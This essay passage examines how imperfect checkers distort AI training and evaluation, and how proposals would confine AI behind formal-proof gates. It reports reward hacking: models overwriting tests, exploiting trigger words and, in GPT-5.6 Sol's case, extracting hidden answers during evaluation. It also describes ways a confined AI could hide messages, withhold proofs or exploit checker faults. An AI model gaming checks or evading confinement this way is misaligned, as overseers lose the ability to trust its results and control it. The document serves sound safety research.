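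This weakens one argument for a plateau, since results can improve steadily for a long time while remaining unusable. But the evidence comes from a single task, and much of that task is writing code. The original experiment had also been public since 2018, so the researcher knew what a correct solution must contain before writing the list. For a question nobody has answered, researchers would have to give credit for partial progress without knowing which parts of an attempt belong in the answer.

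## When passing the check does not mean the work is right

Suppose a developer asks a model to write `unique(xs)`, a function that removes repeated items from a list, and uses a checker to mark the result. The checker can fail in three ways:

- It can accept wrong work. If its only test is that `unique([1, 1, 2])` gives `[1, 2]`, a function that returns `[1, 2]` for every list will pass.
- It can reject right work. The developer never said what order the items should come in, so a function that sorts them is correct. But if a test expects `unique([3, 1, 3])` to give `[3, 1]`, the sorted answer `[1, 3]` will fail.
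- It can check the wrong thing. A checker might establish that, for every possible list, the output contains no repeats. A function that always returns an empty list meets this condition.

Statisticians call a wrong pass a false positive and a wrong fail a false negative. More test inputs would expose the function that always returns `[1, 2]`, but not the one that returns an empty list. The checker for that function already covers every input, but the developer forgot to require that the output keep one copy of each item.

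### Patches that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small study of how well tests predict whether code is usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the tests that the projects' developers had written. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read the code from 15 attempts, four of which had passed, and judged none of it ready to merge into the project. One of the four had the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken people.

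Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and both projects have high standards. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 patches (changes to code) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know who had written which patch.

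The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their test scores (35 points without the adjustment), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

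Some of the rejected patches passed the tests even though they broke other code or left the reported problem unsolved. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. METR does not conclude that models cannot satisfy a maintainer. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a review. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

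Scores from maintainers also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. That difference is no longer statistically significant if METR counts only models that were the best of their time. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how useful a model's code is, but weak evidence that they overstate how fast that code is improving.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

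Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% on its page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

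In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the tests also check for two more bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

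A model that has memorized the original solution can pass such tests, while a model that works only from the description fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled when Django had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least about 10 points of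 the best score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that models often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject correct solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tests that accept incorrect ones. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan had AI models write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan then ran each patch alongside the human fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently on some input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such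 a patch for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

A patch that behaves differently from the human fix isn't always wrong, but a difference on an input that the bug report itself described is stronger evidence of a fault. Sonnet 5.5's patch differed in this way on 21.8% of the tasks. All 49 tasks came from two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark, but they suggest that a test suite good enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next. Repairing a benchmark helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan still found passing patches that behaved differently from the human fix for 23 of 100 tasks in the repaired benchmark.

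### How much random error training can survive

GRPO uses only the verdict, so it reinforces a wrong attempt that passes as strongly as a right one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a model can still learn from a checker that errs at random. The answer depends on the factor by which random errors shrink the training signal, one minus the two error rates. They write it as

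$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's attempt at a task is wrong. In the simplest version of their analysis, with one kind of right attempt and one kind of wrong attempt, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

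Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in this formula except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls. If right attempts pass more often than wrong ones, $p$ falls towards 0, however noisy the checker is. If they pass less often, $p$ rises towards 1 and the model loses the ability it had. If $J$ is 0, the verdicts don't push $p$ either way.

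Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipping some of the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table gives its score after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong attempts that passed | Right attempts that failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
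| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the formula predicts. The theory also implies that noise affects only the speed of learning, so a long enough run with a noisy checker would catch up with a run that uses a clean one. The experiment was too short to confirm this, and the noisy runs were still behind when it ended. The implication fails if training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a noisier checker permanently leaves it with more wrong attempts.

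At the same $J$ of 0.3, wrong passes did more harm than wrong fails. The reason is that few early attempts are right, roughly 13 in 100. A checker that fails 70% of right attempts passes only about four of those 13 and no wrong ones. A checker that passes 70% of wrong attempts passes all 13 right ones and about 61 wrong ones, so more than four fifths of what it rewards is wrong. The order might reverse in a much longer run, because in the equations the share of wrong attempts eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if the checker never fails right work, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

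### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Real checkers seldom make errors at random, and a model can learn to trigger the ones that recur. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and planted errors in the checker. With a sound checker, the model learned to solve 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also passed wrong answers that used the word "python", the model's real success rate fell to 0.6%. When it passed wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the rate stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit an error that let wrong answers with the trigger through only half the time, because doing so offered too little advantage over solving the problems.

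Training is more likely to reinforce tricks on hard tasks. When every honest attempt in a group fails, a single attempt that passes by a trick gets a large positive advantage, and training makes the honest attempts less likely. A good solution may help with only a few kinds of task, but a trick such as overwriting the tests can work on every task with the same weakness, so training reinforces it repeatedly. The fixed layout spread in a similar way, because it earned points from every rubric.

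Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment, *Countdown-Code*, in which models could alter their own tests. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In another part of the experiment, six models first imitated a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that the cheating carried over to tasks outside the training. On programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job interviews, up to 14% of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Most of the models cheated little or not at all, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the weakness of the checker.

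A model can also learn tricks from the examples that developers select for it to imitate. Rajan examined attempts that the developers of an open coding agent had used to train it, all kept because they passed the tests. Of 873 attempts whose text differed from the correct fix, 19.4% also gave a different result on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged most of these differences harmless or unclear but considered 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed security checks from part of a login system. No person labelled the cases, and a second AI reviewer put the share of wrong fixes somewhat higher.

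### The time horizon of a model that cheats

Frontier models also take shortcuts when researchers test them. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

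The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

None of the three treatments is fully satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, but it did conclude from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading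 models.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Sol's behaviour is consistent with training on exploitable checkers, but METR's evaluation doesn't show what caused it. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

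### What a stronger checker still leaves open

Checkers that match answers rarely accept a wrong final answer, but they often reject a right one. According to Gupta and Joshi, checkers with fixed rules reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, often because the model used different notation, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that such rejections deprive the model of a learning signal. In one audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different notation. One set-up accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. Even a checker that made none of these mistakes would pass a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

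Unit tests run the code, so their results don't depend on how a solution looks, unless the tests require a specific name, such as `get_annotation`. But they cover only the inputs someone chose. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by as much as 28.9% because the original tests had been passing many faulty programs.

A proof checker covers every case of the statement it receives. It can't tell whether that is the statement somebody meant to prove. Here is a valid theorem in Lean:

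```
theorem odd_one (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : n > 5) : n = 100 := by omega
```

One theorem states that any whole number both below 3 and above 5 equals 100. It is true only because no such number exists, and the same proof would show that any such number equals 7. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from a project to formalise a standard reference work on mathematical functions. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that describe how light bends around edges. The Lean version assumed that a list of these zeros was complete and in a certain order, but these assumptions contradicted each other. Lean still accepted the proof. A separate check, which translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, had found the statement faithful. Only a review of the proof exposed the contradiction. The project now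 replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

Other badly stated theorems express a different claim from the one intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists missing assumptions and the use of natural numbers where the original problem meant integers. The second mistake can make a false claim true. For example, "$a - b$ is never negative" is false for integers but true for Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0. The paper's audit covered five sets of formal problems and, by Gupta and Joshi's account, reported 4,833 findings and proved 398 of them mechanically. The faults made some problems too easy and others impossible.

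*Algebraic World Model* (2026) measured the limits of proof checking by planting errors in proofs about the rules of games. It reports that Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs but accepted six vacuous theorems, which only a separate audit of the statements caught. Neither Lean nor the audit detected wrong rules in the model of a game, or theorems that referred to the wrong goal. To find those errors, someone has to compare the formal description with the real game.

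AI can help with that comparison. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a Lean project in geometry, the team had a GPT-6 Astra agent search for faults by trying to prove a result stronger than they thought possible. After several hours the agent had not proved it, but it had found two errors in the statements the project took from published papers. One was a mistake in the paper itself, which the Lean version reproduced, and the other was a Lean statement that did not match its source. The team corrected both, then began proving the published results in Lean instead of assuming them, and checked the wording of the main theorems by hand.

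## Why proposals to confine AI choose the same domains

An AI that searches for errors in a theorem is useful even if it sometimes reports false ones, because people can check each report. Proposals for confinement instead deal with an AI that is much more capable than its users and may be trying to deceive them. The usual solution is to accept only work that comes with a formal proof, since a small program can check the proof and users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The proposals differ mainly in how much output they then allow, from a single bit to a complete system that helps run a power grid.

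### A one-bit answer

The strictest proposal is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, written as a dialogue. One speaker suggests an AI that only answers questions, and adds precautions as the other finds ways around them. Sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon doesn't help if its answers can still manipulate the people who read them. Even an AI that only chooses between two policies could pick the one that suits it. The speakers settle on a provability oracle. People choose a theorem and state it in the standard axioms of set theory. The AI submits a proof, a program checks it, and only the verdict, a 1 or a 0, leaves the box. Thermite then destroys the checker so that nobody reads the proof.

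An AI behind such a gate has almost no way to influence anyone. A sound checker never returns 1 for a theorem that has no proof, so the AI can only choose whether to supply a proof when one exists. The sceptic in the dialogue accepts that this might work but thinks it would be useless for making the world safer. Learning that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof would not protect anyone from another, unconfined AI. AI safety research is rarely held up by the lack of a proof for a known theorem, because most of the work is finding out which theorem to prove. If the AI suggested the theorems, it would regain a way to influence people. The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 doesn't remove this doubt, because the company had given its model a list of problems that people had already stated.

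Later variants use the same box to obtain the thing a proof is about, such as a program that meets a specification, one bit at a time. Suppose a working program fits into 1,000 bits. People ask whether there is one that begins with a 0. If there is, they keep the 0. If not, the program must begin with a 1. They then ask about the next bit, and after about 1,000 questions they have the whole program.

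This roundabout method prevents the AI from choosing among the working programs, because the questions always lead to the one that comes first in numerical order. If the AI could choose, it could use its choice to send a message. For example, if a program has 100 places where either of two wordings would work, an AI that writes the program directly can pick any of $2^{100}$ versions, and so can hide 100 bits of information in it.

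When the answer is yes, the AI can back it up with a program and a proof that the program works. Questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a machine can check quickly form a class called NP. A "no" is harder to back up, because the AI has to show that none of up to $2^{999}$ remaining programs works. Interactive proofs can settle many such questions. The checker asks the AI a series of random questions, and an AI defending a false claim will sooner or later contradict itself. If a false claim has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million. Interactive proofs work for every question that a computer could settle using memory that grows only moderately with the question's length, however long the computation takes.

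The AI still decides whether and when to answer. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time removes its control over the timing. But people cannot tell whether an AI that gives no proof failed to find one or withheld it, so over 1,000 questions an AI could influence what they ask next by choosing which proofs to withhold.

### Code and systems that carry proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would allow whole programs out of confinement. They want AI to produce proof-carrying code, which is software with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. People would control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and AI would discover the method, write the program and prove that it meets the specification. The AI may not write the program that checks the proof.

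Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover the methods but conventional software to carry them out, because neural networks are too messy to prove much about. They also want hardware to enforce the rule, so that a processor would not run code without a valid proof, and a machine that makes DNA would not work without a proof that the product was safe. A terrorist who wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus would then face a barrier at every stage, from the design software to the drones.

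Some advocates of provably safe AI claim that only a mathematical proof of safety can guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement which holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. However, the theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof, so a system might be safe even if nobody could ever find the proof. The theorem also applies only to the mathematical description of a computer, and the real machine may behave differently.

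*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, turns these ideas into a general scheme that divides the gate into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, and no output takes effect unless it passes this check.

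They argue that tests alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper's examples of suitable work range from translating a program from the language C into Rust to household robots and stabilising the climate. The specification for the translation requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to have none of the security weaknesses on a list. Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun had to pass more than a million checks, but nobody proved the two versions equivalent, and the checks missed 19 known faults.

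The lead author, David Dalrymple, also designed a research programme around a gate of this kind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, backed it with £59 million. As Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes it, one group of AI models helps experts to write a mathematical model of a task and a specification, and people audit both. Other models train an AI controller for the task and search for a proof that the controller is safe. The proof has to establish that

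$$P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in I,$$

where $I$ is the set of all plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and $p$ is the highest acceptable probability. If the proof passes a checker that is itself formally verified, the controller goes to work, for example in balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. What leaves this box is an autonomous AI system.

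Dalrymple hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only in this way. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, they would have reason to do so if AI used this way could protect humanity against rogue AIs within 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025 the programme abandoned a large part of this plan. Shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the selection of a team to develop the machine learning that the gate required. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, which was consistent with METR's measurements. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon by default.

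The programme also dropped a funding call for uses in physical systems such as power grids. The original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI to users than general-purpose chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Restricting the use of one copy of a model gives little protection if anyone can use a similar model without those restrictions.

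Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* records that £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, moved from machine learning to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

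There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. An American military research programme had skilled attackers try to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, that were built from verified components, and Ammann reports that the components held up. Writing the proofs for such components took people an enormous effort. The new plan is to have large numbers of AI agents write them instead.

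Under the new thesis, the output that people accept from AI is again mostly code, hardware designs and proofs. A checker still checks this output before it reaches the user, but the programme no longer expects the world to confine its most powerful AI this way. ARIA also found a use for the tools in training AI. AI companies are eager for difficult new training tasks, and Dalrymple suggested that they reward models for writing code with a proof that a trusted kernel accepts. This reward would be harder to hack than unit tests, because the proof has to cover every case. He called this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

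### The common-cause argument

ARIA's tools would serve as a gate for AI's output and as a source of rewards for its training. This double use suggests an explanation for the overlap between the domains proposed for confinement and the domains where AI advances fastest:

1. Confinement needs outputs that a machine can check cheaply.
2. RLVR needs attempts that a machine can check cheaply.
3. So a domain that people choose for confinement will usually suit RLVR too.
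4. RLVR makes models better at the kind of work they train on.
5. So developers can train a confined AI hard in its own domain, and it is likely to become very capable there.

On this account, AI became good at mathematics and people proposed confining it to mathematics for the same reason, which is that mathematical results are easy to check. Neither development needs to have caused the other.

The literature on confinement gives this explanation some direct support. In 2023, more than a year before *Tülu 3* named RLVR, Tegmark and Omohundro described finding a proof as a search through a vast number of possible strings of symbols, in which a machine can easily recognise success. A program that checks proofs can be short, and one has only 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro compared the task to Go and chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered, and expected AI to make similar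 progress with proofs.

Intermediate goals can greatly reduce the number of candidates an AI has to search. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. If the AI can split the proof into two halves of 20 choices each and check them separately, there are only about 2.1 million. A proof checker makes this possible because it can check each half as strictly as the whole.

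Dalrymple and colleagues even include reinforcement learning in their design. Writing the proofs that their verifier needs takes highly specialised labour, so they propose an AI that only works with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts. One model translates statements from the mathematical literature into formal language, and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the formal statement has a proof and helps prove other statements as the original did. The translating model learns from correct translations, and the proving model learns from its successful proofs. The proof checker used to confine the AI would therefore also provide the feedback for training it.

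These two papers appeared before reasoning models had made their largest gains in mathematics, so those gains cannot explain the choice of domain. Earlier progress did have some direct influence on the proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a large formal library by 2022 as a sign that their plan was becoming feasible.

There were other reasons for choosing mathematics, which would hold even if no one could use it for training. Dalrymple and colleagues like the theorem-proving AI partly because it would take no actions that affect the world and would learn little about the world outside mathematics and computer science. Engineers had also used formal proof on critical software for decades.

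Checking may be easy in mathematics because it doesn't require a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each approach would offer if it worked. The top level uses no world model and requires a proof that the specification holds in every possible world. Very little outside mathematics can meet this standard. The statement $a + b = b + a$ doesn't depend on the weather, the behaviour of customers or the toxicity of a molecule, so the checker needs only the statement and the proof. The checker is suitable as a gate because it can't be wrong about the world. Training is also easy, because a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same proof under exactly the same conditions, as Dwarkesh's "grindable" tasks require.

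ARIA's experience also fits the argument. If a domain suitable for confinement is also attractive for training, AI companies would likely develop the relevant abilities without public money, as Dalrymple came to expect. But he mentioned METR's time horizons, which cover software tasks in general and don't isolate the effect of RLVR. He would have had the same reason to change course if something else had improved the models.

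The first premise needs a qualification, because a gate may have to judge only one output and so can often use a slow check. If a proof about a new grid controller took a week to check, the operator could wait, but a week per check would be impractical for a training run that needs millions of verdicts. For a gate, an untrustworthy verdict is a much more serious problem than a slow one.

### Errors that training forgives

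Suppose a checker wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of bad outputs. If $N$ bad outputs arrive at the gate and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

In training, the same errors only weaken the signal. If the checker never rejects good work, the signal keeps $1-f$ of its full strength. The table compares the two effects for 1,000 bad outputs.

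| Bad outputs that wrongly pass | Training signal that remains | Chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 1% |

A developer would hardly notice during training if a checker wrongly accepted 0.1% of bad outputs. But if the same checker screened 1,000 dangerous programs before release, it would more likely than not let at least one through. Reducing that risk to 1% would require an error rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000. With only 10 dangerous programs, the risk would be about 1% even at the 0.1% error rate.

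Assuming that a checker's errors are independent is optimistic, because checkers usually repeat the same kinds of error. An AI that had found such a weakness could get every later bad output through, so the calculation may greatly understate the risk from an AI that looks for weaknesses.

Using the same checker for training and as the gate makes this worse, because training searches for whatever passes. A fault that lets through one bad attempt in 100,000 would let through about 50 in 5 million, and R1-Zero made roughly 5 million attempts in total. If one of these attempts passes and the other 15 in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, and the model starts learning to exploit the fault. By the time the developer puts the model behind the gate, it may exploit the fault often. A developer can reduce this danger by reading a sample of the attempts that passed and by using a separately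 written checker as the gate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, on a scale from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and automated tools that continually generate new inputs to try to make a system fail are at level 4 or 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the space of possibilities the tests have covered. Formal proof is at level 9, or level 10 if people can understand it. The scale is for AI systems, but the order would be much the same for ordinary programs. RLVR has worked well with unit tests, which belong near the bottom of the scale.

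The overlap between the two uses is therefore only partial. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Domain | Suitability for training | Suitability for confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested code | High, because tests are quick and can give partial credit | Low, because the code may do anything on inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof | High, once the model can find some proofs | High, if people have stated the right theorem |
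| Verified hardware | Medium, because a program can check a design but not a manufactured chip | Medium, because the proof covers the design and the chip may differ from it |
| Board games | Very high, because the rules decide who won and a model can play against itself | Low, because the moves are harmless but of little use outside the game |

Some domains, such as board games, are ideal for training but of no interest for confinement. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself. But the point of confinement is to get something valuable out of the AI, and restricting it to chess would defeat that purpose.

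Unit-tested code is valuable and accounts for much of AI's recent progress, but unit tests are a weak safeguard. A proposal to let an AI release "checked" code would therefore have to specify the kind of check. Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple, and Ammann all call for proofs in their proposals.

A program can check a chip's logic against its specification as strictly as it checks a theorem, but the manufactured chip may differ from the design. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and when the capacitor is full it opens a back door. No proof about the original design would reveal it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the underlying hardware. They discuss remedies such as verified manufacturing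 and sensors that detect tampering, which an AI can't practise on millions of times a day.

Only formal proof rates highly in both columns. The common-cause argument therefore applies fully to formal mathematics and verified software. For code in general, it explains the speed of progress but does not support the idea that the domain is safe.

### A stronger AI behind the same gate

If confinement and training favour the same domain, the confined AI will be most powerful in the work that people let it do. Supporters of confinement see this as an advantage, because in their designs safety comes from checking the AI's output and doesn't depend on the AI being weak. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no degree of intelligence allows an AI to prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can check a proof without knowing whether its author is on their side.

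Dalrymple's design follows the same principle. It limits the models that help people write specifications to roughly human ability, because people rely on their advice. The AI that searches for proofs and the controller it certifies may far exceed human ability, because a checker examines the result and people don't need to understand how the AI found the proof. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that writing down the rules of chess is much easier than writing a program that plays it well.

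A stronger prover would also make a confined AI more useful. The main practical complaint about formal verification has been its cost, and a weak AI could prove only simple facts about small programs. An AI that could prove the security of a whole operating system in a day would give people a reason to accept confinement. In terms of Dalrymple's game-theoretic model, better provers raise the share of AI's value that people can get while keeping the guarantee, which makes agreement easier. Yudkowsky's doubt would remain for problems that people don't know how to state, but people can at least partly specify what much valuable software is for.

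This reply is convincing about the proof itself. If the checker is sound, training the AI for longer cannot make a false theorem pass. But the gate also includes the program that implements the checker's logic, the computer it runs on, the people who write the specification and any other way for information to get out. A better prover can also be better at finding faults in these parts, particularly if it knows as much about software as it does about mathematics. So as the prover improves, the arrangement becomes more useful, but its weakest part also comes under more strain. Keeping the checker small helps, because people can examine a few hundred lines of code very closely.

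Some of the designs rely on more than the check for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues would use an AI below a certain level of general capability to write proofs, and rely partly on what it doesn't know. Ammann, whose programme assumes that people need not trust AI agents blindly, concedes that how much AI can help them still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". An uncooperative AI could withhold proofs, or suggest specifications with gaps it could exploit.

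### Specifications, outside abilities and running code

A proof is worth no more than the specification, which can be wrong in the ways that vacuous Lean theorems and incomplete tests are wrong. When the output acts in the physical world, the specification becomes much harder to write. Dalrymple gives an example of what one might look like:

$$P\big(\text{someone suffers harm with the AI in control who would not if it did nothing}\big) < \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

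Before a machine can check this, somebody has to define harm mathematically and predict what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that simpler substitutes tend to fail once a powerful AI optimises for them. They suggest starting with narrow properties, such as nobody being able to log in to a computer without the right credentials. Ammann writes that once AI can do the proving, people have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore includes research on tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

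The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the consequences. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality over $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A grid controller might make one decision a minute, using a model that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. After 1,000 decisions, or less than 17 hours, the guarantee has fallen to 37%. To guarantee 99% over a year, the model could be wrong no more than about once in 50 million steps. These are worst-case figures, because many errors would do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring for signs that the model has failed, and switching to a simpler backup system if it has. A theorem of pure mathematics needs none of these safeguards, which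 is another reason why proposals that promise a lot narrow their scope towards mathematics.

Another objection is that confinement restricts which outputs people use but doesn't remove the model's other abilities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their theorem prover to learn little about the outside world because it would be trained only on mathematics and computer science. But that literature includes decades of research on breaking codes and attacking computers. Their training plan also begins with general language models that are capable enough, by their definition, to substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or to show some ability to act autonomously. Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses frontier models throughout, and these have been trained on much of the web.

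Training for the confined task may strengthen such abilities further, because gains in mathematics carry over to some other kinds of work, though researchers disagree about how far. The checker protects people only as long as everyone who has the model uses it. A thief who copied the model's parameters, or a company that decided to sell it as a general assistant, would have a powerful AI without the checker. A model that had learned only formal proof would be less dangerous in those cases. But R1-Zero's training worked because its base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, and it is unclear whether a developer could get a strong prover from much narrower data.

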